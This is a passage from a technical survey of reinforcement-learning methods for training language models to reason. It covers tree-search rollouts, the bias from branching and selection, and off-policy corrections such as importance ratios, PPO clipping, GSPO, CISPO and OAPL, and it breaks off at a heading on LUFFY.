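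Instead of working down from the root in each round, *DeepSearch* compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree and expands the one with the highest score,

$$F(s)=0.4\tanh\big(Q_{\text{parent}}(s)\big)+0.01\sqrt{d(s)/d_{\max}},$$

where $Q_{\text{parent}}$ is the average value of the parent node, $d$ is the node's depth and $d_{\max}$ is the depth limit. The depth term is so small that it mainly breaks ties. On 1,200 very hard problems, this rule needed about 10% fewer rounds than standard selection. It also raised the average reward of a path from −0.82 to −0.65. As a correct path scores 1 and any other −1, this is equivalent to an increase from 9% to 17.5% correct.

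If a round of search finds no correct answer, the system picks the wrong path with the lowest average entropy, where the model was most confident, and passes a value of −1 back along it. Steps near the end receive most of the penalty. The reasoning is that confident errors reflect systematic mistakes, while uncertain ones are mostly noise. Choosing the most confident wrong path gave a final average of 62.95%, against 62.09% for a random wrong path and 61.90% for the least confident one.

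It is unclear why this works, because the published formula doesn't seem to penalize the path. The formula defines a step's advantage as its value minus the average reward of all final answers in the tree. If every answer is wrong, that average is −1. No step can have a value below −1, so the formula, taken literally, never gives a negative advantage on such a tree.

When the search finds a solution but the model still fails the problem after training on it, *DeepSearch* stores the solution trace. The next time the problem comes up, the system skips the search and combines the stored trace with ordinary samples from the current model. This saves computation and guarantees at least one correct trace in the group. However, the stored trace is off-policy data because an earlier version of the model generated it. The system also deletes wrong traces that contain garbled text or endless repetition,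 since training on these often causes collapse.

The table compares 50 steps of this training with simply continuing the earlier reinforcement learning. Scores are averages in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training after the first 3,000 steps | Additional steps | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70 |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
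| Continued, with KL penalty | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
| Continued, with KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| *DeepSearch* | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

The headline claim of 5.7 times fewer GPU hours is based on comparing *DeepSearch* with the longest run, which scored no higher than a run less than half as long. A fairer comparison is with the 326-hour run, which *DeepSearch* beat by 1.17 points using the same amount of computation. The improvement is small, but continued training did not achieve it in any of the runs tested.

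Adding tree search alone did not produce this result. A first version with a simple value update scored 60.27%, worse than the starting model. Changes to how values pass back through the tree and how the system turns them into advantages raised the average to 62.32%, and the new selection rule added the last 0.63 points. With so many design choices and such small differences, the result needs confirmation on other models.

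### Trees for agents and programs

An agent that uses tools has natural steps, whereas splitting a mathematical argument into steps is somewhat arbitrary. In each step, the agent writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes each of these steps one node of the tree. Its method is called Tree-GRPO, a name that *DeepSearch* also uses for an unrelated training objective.

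The agent first writes a few complete traces for a question. The system then picks random steps in those traces and has the agent continue again from each. Two starting traces with two new branches each give six traces, using about as many tokens and tool calls as four traces written from scratch. Saving tool calls matters when each search costs money.

Ji and colleagues compute two advantages for each trace, one relative to the other traces in its tree and one relative to all the traces for the question, and add them. The within-tree advantages sum to zero across the tree, so they largely cancel on text that every trace shares. The net signal falls on the steps where the traces diverge, which indirectly gives credit to individual steps. For rewards of 0 and 1, Ji and colleagues show that the gradient from the within-tree advantages has the same form as the gradient of DPO on pairs of steps,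 with a different weight. This method is therefore a close equivalent, within reinforcement learning, of training on Xie and colleagues' preference pairs, and it needs no separate dataset.

The next table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B on questions that require combining several facts. The budget is expressed as the number of complete traces it would allow per question, and the tree column gives the accuracy for the best tree shape tested.

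| Budget per question | Independent traces | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

A tree with a budget of 4 did better than independent traces with a budget of 16. The advantage was greatest with the smallest budget, where the model barely learned from independent traces to use the search tool more than once. At a budget of 4, using the tree's traces with ordinary group advantages raised accuracy from 31.8% to 33.8%, and adding the within-tree comparison raised it to 36.8%. The step credit from this comparison contributed more than the extra traces. The opposite was true in TreeRL, possibly because an agent's steps are more distinct decisions than a few sentences of mathematics. Used on its own, the within-tree comparison caused training to collapse because three traces per tree gave too noisy a baseline, but it worked with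 seven.

The benefit was 10.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 3.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. On questions that need only one search, most gains were below 2 points, because a tree two steps deep leaves little to compare.

A later comparison did not reproduce the result for Qwen2.5-7B. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 39.8% for Tree-GRPO and 44.5% for plain GRPO on the same four multi-step benchmarks. It weights the averages by the number of questions in each benchmark and uses a different training set-up, so the figures are not directly comparable with Ji and colleagues'. The ranking of the two methods still reversed, which suggests that Tree-GRPO's advantage on this model depends on the details of training.

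Programming also divides naturally into ideas and the code that implements them. A good idea can fail because of a trivial bug, so a single program is weak evidence of the idea's worth. In *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model propose four ideas per prompt and write four programs for each. They scored each idea mainly by its best two programs, then compared the ideas with one another and each program with the others written for the same idea.

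Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested this inside existing systems that improve algorithms by repeated search. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, one such system found routes 11.3% longer than the reference. Adding GRPO raised this to 13.4%, while the tree version reduced it to 7.9%. Results in other settings were mixed, and GRPO did slightly better than the tree version with a different search system on the same problem. All methods evaluated 20,000 programs, but the researchers did not equalize tokens or computing time.

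### Branching for variety

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used a tree for a different purpose. Independent traces often differ only in wording, such as "compute" in place of "calculate", and then follow the same reasoning to the same answer. A group of near-copies tends to be all right or all wrong and gives no gradient. Their method, LATR, tries to make the traces in a group really different:

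1. Branching: each trace continues with its most probable token. If another token is nearly as probable, LATR starts a new trace with that token.
2. Lookahead: both versions continue for a fixed number of tokens.
3. Pruning: LATR compares the two passages token by token and deletes the new trace if they are too similar.

Once the group is full, the surviving traces continue with ordinary sampling. LATR does not assign credit to individual steps, and it passes the finished traces to GRPO or DAPO. Because the model will sample without LATR after training, Xing and colleagues mixed LATR's traces with ordinary ones and reduced LATR's share as training went on.

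With Qwen2.5-3B and *DAPO*, LATR raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.7% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and from 26.8% to 32.5% on held-out problems from *DAPO*'s mathematics dataset. On Countdown, it matched the baseline's best result after 150 steps instead of 450. Pass@8 rose less, by 3.5 points on Countdown and from 53.1% to 54.1% on the mathematics problems. LATR therefore improved the model's reliability on problems it could sometimes solve more than it extended the range of problems it could solve. It also increased variety only modestly. Eight traces from the untrained model contained 6.9 different answers on average with LATR, compared with 6.3 with ordinary sampling.

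With LATR, answers on Countdown became about 24% shorter, although the method doesn't assign credit to individual steps. Finer credit therefore can't fully explain the shorter answers that *TreeRPO* and *TreeAdv* report. Xing and colleagues suggest that exposure to more varied solutions helps the model find efficient ones.

### Why a tree is not an ordinary sample

The usual policy-gradient estimate relies on independent traces. In most of these methods, the model draws every token from its own current distribution, so the importance ratio, which corrects for text from another distribution, is 1. The ratio therefore doesn't correct the distortion, which comes from how often each part of the tree appears in the data.

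In the worked example for TreeRL, the model chose A once and B once at the root, and the search then branched more under A. Counting leaves gives a success rate of 3/6, or 0.5. This overstates the model's success because the extra branching gives A more weight than B. Since the model chose each once, a better estimate is the average of their values, 0.75 and 0, which is 0.375.

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) proved in *OPTS-TTPO* that a weighting removes this error. The root has a weight of 1, and each node divides its weight equally among its children. In the example, A and B get 0.5 each, the four leaves under A get 0.125 each, and the two under B get 0.25 each. The weights of the three correct leaves then add up to 0.375. With this weighting, the gradient from a tree equals the ordinary policy gradient on average, provided the search decides where to branch without using anything that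 comes after that point.

They measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B by comparing gradients from trees with a reference gradient from many independent traces. Without branching, the relative bias was 0.125, presumably because the reference was an estimate too. With 15 additional endings per trace, the bias rose to 0.488 when every token in the tree counted equally, but stayed at about 0.125 with the weights. The unweighted gradient still pointed in nearly the right direction. In the largest test, its cosine similarity to the reference was 0.947, compared with 0.988 for the weighted gradient (1 means the same direction).

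### When the search looks at the results

The proof does not cover a search that uses earlier results to decide where to branch, although that is often the reason for searching. Suppose the model succeeds half the time from some point, and the search samples one ending, stops if it is correct, and otherwise samples one more. The estimated value is 1 if the first ending is correct. If it is wrong, the estimate is the mean of 0 and the second ending's score, which has an expected value of 0.25. The overall expected estimate is therefore 0.625, higher than the true success rate of 0.5, even though every ending came from the current model.

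Lu and colleagues accept some of this bias in exchange for finding more successes. Their search uses a learned value model to find the point where a new ending is predicted to bring the greatest improvement. When it works back through the tree, it uses the value of the best ending at each branching point instead of the average, which in the example would raise the estimate to 0.75. The opening of a trace receives credit for the best ending found so far, even if the model rarely writes that ending. Lu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting bias, which shrinks as the share of traces with extra branches falls, but they do not remove the bias.

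They compared the method with PPO, an older algorithm that also uses a learned value model, using the same number of traces per update. Across four Qwen3 models, the method's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.3 points higher than PPO's, and its pass@32 was 0.4 to 2.3 points higher. On the strongest model, Qwen3-8B, the method reached 68.8%, against 67.9% for PPO and 68.9% for *DAPO*, so it no longer had an advantage over DAPO, the best simple method.

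Fu and colleagues identified a problem in methods that branch at surprising steps. These methods branch where the model's original step was unlikely, but the new steps beside it are ordinary samples. If unlikely steps tend to be mistakes, the original will score lower than its siblings on average. That low score may be correct for the step, but averaging it into the parent's value treats an unusual draw as a typical one and makes the parent's value too low.

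They tested for this in an agent that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Original steps scored 0.076 lower than new ones from the same point, with a 95% interval of 0.056 to 0.096. Two new steps differed by less than 0.001. Their method, SIPO, makes three changes to an existing tree method called AT²PO:

- It rescales the surprise scores in each round, so that the penalty for branching repeatedly at the same point keeps the same strength as the model changes.
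- It samples two new steps at each of three points instead of one at each of six, which gives more comparisons between ordinary samples.
- It estimates how strongly surprise predicts failure and adjusts the values of the original steps accordingly.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the three changes together raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 43.0% to 46.6%. Adjusting the values, which directly corrects for selection, added 0.4 points alone and 1.8 on top of the other two changes. The improvement over AT²PO in Fu and colleagues' main comparison was smaller, from 45.8% to 46.6%, and in the other tests it was between 0.5 and 1.5 points. For each run, they reported the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, which tends to inflate results.

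### How much the bias matters in practice

Most tree methods do not correct for these effects. TreeRL chooses its branching points by surprisal, as AT²PO does, and its square-root factor limits repeated training on shared text without correcting the estimates. Ji and colleagues choose branching points at random, so the results can't influence the choice, but they still count all leaves equally. *DeepSearch* selects paths by both result and confidence without correcting for either. *TRACE* (2026) changes where the tree branches but keeps the update rules of existing tree methods. All of these report gains over independent sampling or random branching, so an uncorrected tree can still be useful.

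The best evidence of how much ignoring the problem hurts performance comes from five simulated robots, on which Lu and colleagues' full method improved final returns over PPO by 18.7% on average. Without the branch weights, the improvement was 11.5%. They did not repeat this comparison with language models, for which the only evidence is the measured gradients and SIPO's small gains.

The damage is greater when the search forces the model to write tokens it gives very low probability. LATR forces some tokens, and its only protections are that they must be nearly as probable as the model's most likely token and that training gradually returns to ordinary sampling. When Xing and colleagues branched at random tokens instead, the KL divergence from the starting model reached 1.0 within 50 steps, and accuracy on Countdown ended at 69.6%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary sampling. Counting branches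 correctly would not have been enough to fix this, because the text no longer came from the model's own distribution.

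## What off-policy data is, and how objectives handle it

When a search forces a model to generate tokens it would rarely choose, the text is off-policy, and applying the policy gradient to it without correction gives a biased update. Some methods reweight the text to correct this bias. Others change the objective so that it has the same solution regardless of which policy generated the text.

### Definition and sources

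A trace is on-policy if every token came from the current policy's distribution, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$, and off-policy if any token came from another distribution. The distribution that produced the text is the behaviour policy, written $\mu$ here. The definition depends only on how the text was produced, so if a person and the current policy wrote the same solution, only the policy's copy would be on-policy.

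Sampling settings can also make text off-policy. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. The table lists the main sources of off-policy text, roughly from nearest to furthest from the current policy.

| Source of the text | Why its probabilities differ | Are the behaviour probabilities available? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different software | Rounding and other numerical differences | Yes |
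| Older version of the model | Updates since the text was generated | Yes |
| Same model, different prompt | Extra text, such as a hint that training leaves out | Yes |
| Different model | Different training | Only with access to that model's probabilities |
| Human | No model produced the text | No |

The order is only approximate, since a model may be closer to a related model trained on similar data than to its own checkpoint from hundreds of updates earlier.

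Data can be off-policy even when the weights are identical, because large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities. The differences were small and bounded in an ordinary model, but a few were very large in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change which parts such a model uses. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example of how rounding can depend on the order of addition. In a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

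Older versions of the model generate some of the data because waiting for every trace to finish before each update would leave chips idle. A long trace can span several updates, so different versions of the model write different parts of it. A fresh batch also becomes off-policy if the system splits it into several updates, since the model has changed by the second one.

Human text has no behaviour probabilities, so any method that needs them has to assume values for them. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, trained partly on human-written mathematics solutions and assumed that the ideal policy gives each one a probability close to 1. That can't be true when a solution has many good phrasings. The next section covers how Yan and colleagues handled the same problem with text from a stronger model.

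### Borderline cases

Suppose someone else writes the first paragraph of a solution and the model continues it. The whole trace is off-policy, but the continuation is on-policy given the paragraph. If the model is trained only on the continuation, the data are on-policy for a modified problem that includes the paragraph in the prompt. The model might write that paragraph on its own only once in a billion attempts, so learning to continue from it doesn't guarantee progress on the original problem.

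Discarding wrong answers is another unclear case. Training on the model's own fresh, correct traces is a form of on-policy learning, even though those traces no longer follow the model's distribution, which includes wrong ones. Discarding a wrong trace has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, as the policy gradient does when the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline. The traces become off-policy if the model trains on them again after several updates.

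### Why whole-trace ratios explode

Importance sampling corrects an average by reweighting the samples. For any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on the trace,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. If the current policy writes a trace 20% of the time and the behaviour policy wrote it 10% of the time, each copy gets a weight of 2. The correction is exact as long as the behaviour policy could have produced every trace that the current policy can. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens break this condition, and reweighting cannot correct for traces that the behaviour policy never produces.

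The probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so its ratio is the product of the token ratios. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the behaviour policy did, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the ratio is about 0.00004.

These are the extremes, in which every difference points the same way. If the differences are random, most of them cancel, and the ratio typically falls between 0.7 and 1.4. But the average squared ratio grows exponentially with length. With random differences of 3% over 10,000 tokens, it is about 8,000, so it takes roughly 8,000 reweighted traces to match one on-policy trace.

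The ratio still averages 1 over the behaviour policy's traces, but only because a few very large values balance many tiny ones. Do and colleagues still use whole-trace ratios. They observe that the weights usually shrink as traces get longer, and see this as an advantage because it favours concise reasoning.

### Token-level ratios and PPO clipping

GRPO and most of its relatives weight each token by its own ratio,

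$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A 1% difference now changes a token's weight by only 1%, however long the trace is, but the result is biased. Yu and colleagues explain that the ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the distribution of the text before it. It also doesn't correct what comes after the token.

For example, suppose an older version of the model started half its solutions with a diagram and completed 20% of those correctly. The current version starts with a diagram 90% of the time and completes 80% of those correctly. The ratio for choosing a diagram is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which is right, but the credit for that choice still reflects the old 20% success rate. Steps that follow a diagram also get too little weight overall, because only half the solutions in the data start with one, instead of 90%. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy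 Gradient Estimation* (2026) states more formally that token-level and whole-trace ratios give unbiased estimates of different quantities.

PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends, adds clipping. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(w_tA,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than 20%, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens once the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen by more than 20%.

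Clipping removes the gradient that would push the policy further past the limit, but it can't bring the policy back. The first update on a batch starts with ratios of 1, so clipping has no effect on it, and one large step can carry the policy well past the limit. Clipping also adds bias. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a token whose ratio is above the upper limit and whose true advantage is zero, but whose estimated advantage is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability. Clipping removes the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, so the average becomes $-\sigma/2$ instead of zero.

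*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that clipping also doesn't fix a mismatch between the program that generates text and the program that trains the model. The usual PPO ratio compares two versions of the model inside the training program. At the first update the two versions are identical, so the ratio is exactly 1 even if the generating program used different probabilities. Many systems therefore multiply by a second ratio, the training program's probability divided by the generating program's.

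That second ratio needs a cap too. Yu and colleagues found that, on a trained mixture-of-experts model, using the ratio uncapped made their bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times larger than it was with no correction. A fixed cap mostly affects low-probability tokens. For example, if a token's odds differ fivefold between the two programs, the ratio is 1.04 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.1. Their method lowers the cap as the token's probability rises, so that it treats the same relative difference in odds equally at every probability. It had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

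### GSPO and CISPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives every token in a trace the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

The reasoning is that the reward applies to the whole trace, so the weight should as well. For the trace that is 21,000 times as likely under the current policy, $s$ is only 1.01. A ratio this close to 1 keeps the variance low but hardly corrects the distribution, so it is mainly useful for deciding which traces to clip.

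MiniMax's CISPO caps each token's weight but keeps its gradient. Under PPO, a rare token that starts a useful change of direction in the reasoning soon reaches the upper limit and drops out of the update, whereas CISPO keeps it in at the capped weight. The cap introduces bias because tokens beyond the limits count too little or too much. CISPO also doesn't stop the policy from moving further on those tokens.

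The next table shows the number that multiplies a token's gradient under each rule. The limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and the token is in a 1,000-token trace where all the other tokens have a ratio of 1.

| Rule | Ratio 3, advantage +1 | Ratio 3, advantage −1 | Ratio 0.5, advantage +1 | Ratio 0.5, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio, unclipped | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| PPO clipping | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 |
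| CISPO | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| GSPO, before clipping | 1.001 | −1.001 | 0.999 | −0.999 |

PPO leaves the −3 unclipped because the policy has moved in the wrong direction there, and the full gradient can push it back. A single token like this can still dominate an update.

These differences matter little when the data are nearly on-policy. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on fresh traces with matched budgets. Accuracy averaged over four mathematics benchmarks was 41.3% with PPO, 41.4% with DAPO and 41.3% with GSPO. The choice of objective matters more with older data. In Bai and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell sharply when models of 8 and 32 billion parameters were trained with CISPO. A later section covers this kind of failure.

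### What happens without a correction

Marek and Ryabinin isolate the error in a policy gradient that doesn't correct for the mismatch between the trainer's probabilities and those of the program that generates text. Suppose every trace earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 but the generating program gives it 0.6, the token appears 60% of the time, and the average update raises the trainer's probability towards 0.6. If the data were on-policy, the average update would be zero.

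They call this pull drift. At each point in a trace, the expected update is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward or advantage, $s$ is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ under the behaviour policy. Only the covariance term depends on which tokens led to success. When the average reward is positive, the drift term is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the behaviour policy's text.

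Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from other models because, according to Marek and Ryabinin, a fixed teacher gives the model a fixed target. In reinforcement learning, however, the generating program receives the updated weights and adds its bias again, so the error compounds. In the example, the trainer moves towards 0.6 and the generator then uses something closer to 0.7. GRPO's baseline makes the average advantage zero for the whole group but not at each point within a trace, so it reduces drift without removing it.

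Token ratios remove drift exactly, but capping the ratios brings some of it back. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract $\bar s$ directly, which requires only the generator's most likely tokens at each step. On models of up to 30 billion parameters, their method matched or beat ratio-based corrections when the generator ran at reduced numerical precision.

### OAPL: fitting the ratio instead of multiplying by it

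Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, do not use importance ratios as weights. Their method, OAPL, starts from an objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes distance from the policy that generated the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one trace to another can't improve the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each trace's probability to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, shows that $r-\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ must have the same value for every trace. Calling this value $V^\star$ and solving for it gives

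$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-V^\star)/\beta},\qquad V^\star=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The average in $V^\star$ is over the behaviour policy, so a group of its traces can supply an estimate $\hat V$. OAPL then trains the model to satisfy the equation by least squares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-(r_i-\hat V)\right)^2.$$

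With an accurate $\hat V$, the ideal policy makes every term zero, so it minimizes the sum no matter which traces the data contain. The ratio enters only as a logarithm, so a value of 21,000 becomes about 10. If an update raises a trace's probability too far, the term inside the brackets changes sign and the next update lowers the probability again. PPO clipping can't make this correction.

With $\beta=1$ and two correct traces in a group of eight, the average of $e^{r}$ is $(2e+6)/8=1.43$, and its logarithm is $\hat V=0.357$. Each correct trace should become $e^{0.643}=1.90$ times as likely and each wrong one $e^{-0.357}=0.70$ times as likely. If the group is representative, the success rate rises from 25% to 47.5%. OAPL then copies the new weights to the generating program and starts again from there. Three such rounds, each reaching its optimum, would raise the success rate to 87%. If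 all eight traces fail, $\hat V$ is 0 and every target ratio is 1, so OAPL, like GRPO, can't learn from the problem.

The published runs differ from this derivation because they use $\beta=1$ to compute the value but $\beta=0.001$ in the squared error. In the example, this raises the target for a correct trace's log-ratio from 0.643 to 643. For ordinary changes in probability, the penalty barely matters, and the method behaves much like a plain policy gradient on old data with advantages of 0.643 and −0.357.

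### OAPL's results

Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, copying its weights to the generator every 50 updates. They compared OAPL with GRPO with importance sampling, whose data were at most one update old. OAPL scored higher in pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on all three sets of 2025 competition problems (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO). The figures average each run's best accuracy, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. They also tried four combinations of OAPL's two coefficients and reported the best, but mention no similar search for GRPO.

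For programming, they tried to reproduce DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified GRPO. They started from the same base model, generated eight answers per problem, dropped the problems with no correct answer and trained for about 400 updates on this fixed set. They then used the new model to generate answers to 4,000 problems and trained it on those answers for four more passes.

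The model trained with OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using about 200,000 generated answers compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. DeepCoder's total falls to about 580,000 after adjusting for the shorter length limit on some of its answers. OAPL's score came from the best of four checkpoints, and DeepCoder scored lower in this test than its developers had reported. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn to reason from data more than 400 updates old without importance weights.

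### Other regression objectives

Other methods use the same equation without estimating $V^\star$. Since $r-\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ is equal for all traces at the optimum, training can minimize its variance within a group. In the example, it is $1-\log 1.90=0.36$ for a correct trace and $0-\log 0.70=0.36$ for a wrong one, so the variance is zero. AGRO (Tang et al., 2025) uses this idea for both on-policy and off-policy data. REBEL and Kimi K2's training also used squared errors with group averages as baselines.

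Cheng and colleagues measure the ratio against the starting model, which stays fixed, instead of the policy that generated the text. The target for a trace then depends only on its reward, its probability under the starting model and a constant for the problem. The method can therefore use text from people or other models without knowing how likely its source was to produce it. The source still affects training by determining which traces the data contain. Because the reference is fixed, the policy takes one large step from the starting model, whereas OAPL takes a series of smaller steps from successive versions of the model.

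### Implicit pessimism

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, argue that OAPL works for a different reason from the one in its derivation. Let $\rho=\pi/\mu$ be the ratio for a trace and $A=r-\hat V$ its advantage. Expanding the square shows that minimizing OAPL's loss is the same as maximizing the average of

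$$A\log\rho-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\log\rho)^2$$

over the behaviour policy's traces. The target ratio is $e^{A/\beta}$, but the probabilities must also sum to 1, and the solution is

$$\log\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta},$$

with the same constant $\tau$ for every trace of the problem.

If the target ratios average exactly 1 over the behaviour policy, $\tau$ is zero and the policy can reach them all. If they average more than 1, they require a total probability above 1, so $\tau$ is positive and every ratio falls short of its target, with the largest shortfall for the traces that the policy favours most. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism because the policy relies less on the traces that look best in a small sample. If the targets average less than 1, $\tau$ is negative and the ratios exceed their targets, again by the most for the traces that the policy favours most.

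Adding a constant to every advantage changes the policy that training aims for, so the baseline does more than reduce noise. Sakhi and colleagues show that OAPL's original formula, with a single $\beta$, puts $\tau$ below zero. This happens because the targets average 1 within each group, but the value estimate varies from group to group, and averaging the logarithm of a trace's target over many groups gives a result that is slightly too low. Using a much larger $\beta$ for the value than for the squared error, as Ritter and colleagues did, makes $\tau$ positive. On this account, the method became stable because of this change, which had looked like a practical adjustment.

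They propose using the advantage $r-\bar r+\beta$ instead, where $\bar r$ is the group average. This choice guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1. The table shows both targets for a problem with a 25% success rate, treating the group averages as exact.

| $\beta$ | Success rate at the optimum of reward minus KL penalty (%) | Success rate with the shifted advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
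| 0.1 | 99.99 | 88.0 |

With a small $\beta$, the usual target puts almost all the probability on the traces that succeeded, while the shifted target keeps 12% on the others. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the shifted version stayed stable at values of $\beta$ and staleness where OAPL's entropy collapsed or its reward became erratic.

Those tests ran OAPL with one $\beta$ for both purposes. They show that the original formula is fragile, but not that the shifted advantage beats the version Ritter and colleagues used. The argument for a negative $\tau$ also has a gap, because it relies on averaging a trace's target over many groups, and a trace of several thousand tokens will almost never appear twice. Any averaging has to happen between similar traces through the model's shared parameters, a process the theory doesn't describe.

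### Where the theories disagree

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study when an off-policy update leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They prove that if the update gives each trace one weight and one baseline, only two approaches can work. The first uses whole-trace importance ratios, which have exponential variance. The second uses a KL penalty with a baseline equal to $V^\star$, which makes every advantage zero at the optimum, so the weights no longer matter. This second approach requires each token to lead to a predictable next state, which is true for plain text but not for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

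Bai and colleagues prove that token-level ratios can work too, which is compatible with this result because their update gives each token its own weight and advantage. The update subtracts a penalty from each token's advantage, based on how far the probabilities of that token and all later ones have moved from those of a recent reference policy. At the optimum, the reward minus this penalty depends only on the text before the token. The token ratio then makes the average update zero for any baseline, even if several older versions of the model wrote the data. Their practical version limits the penalty and rescales the advantages, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

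The main disagreement is about the pull towards the behaviour policy. Raising all advantages by a constant $\delta$ has the same effect as adding supervised fine-tuning on the behaviour policy's traces with weight $\delta$. Marek and Ryabinin treat drift in this direction as an error to remove. Sakhi and colleagues add this pull deliberately, with a weight of $\beta$ regardless of the amount of data. Cao and colleagues also call it pessimism, and show that with it, their guarantee only requires data covering the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy that training might produce. But in their analysis the weight should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of problems, because a permanent pull keeps the policy away from the optimum.

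The type of mismatch may explain part of this disagreement. An older copy of the model, which OAPL keeps fixed for 50 updates or more, pulls the policy back towards where it was. A numerical bias in the generating program can instead push the policy in a new direction after every update, which is the feedback that Marek and Ryabinin describe.

The experiments also conflict on whether importance ratios help. Ritter and colleagues' method, OAPL, did better without them than GRPO did with them. Bai and colleagues' method worked better with token-level ratios than without them, and it beat GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.58 percentage points. Both methods penalize distance from a recent version of the model, while the GRPO baselines in both papers only clip. The penalty may therefore account for more of the improvement than the presence or absence of ratios.

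## Solutions from other models or people as training targets

The usual way to learn from a stronger model is to run SFT on that model's correct traces, then reinforcement learning on the student model's own attempts. SFT raises the student's success rate, so reinforcement learning starts with more correct attempts to learn from.

When SFT comes before reinforcement learning, it trains on every outside trace, including those for problems the student could already solve. Reinforcement learning then uses no outside solutions, even for problems that the student still always fails. Methods that mix the two aim to use outside solutions throughout training, mainly where the student's own attempts fail.

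### LUFFY

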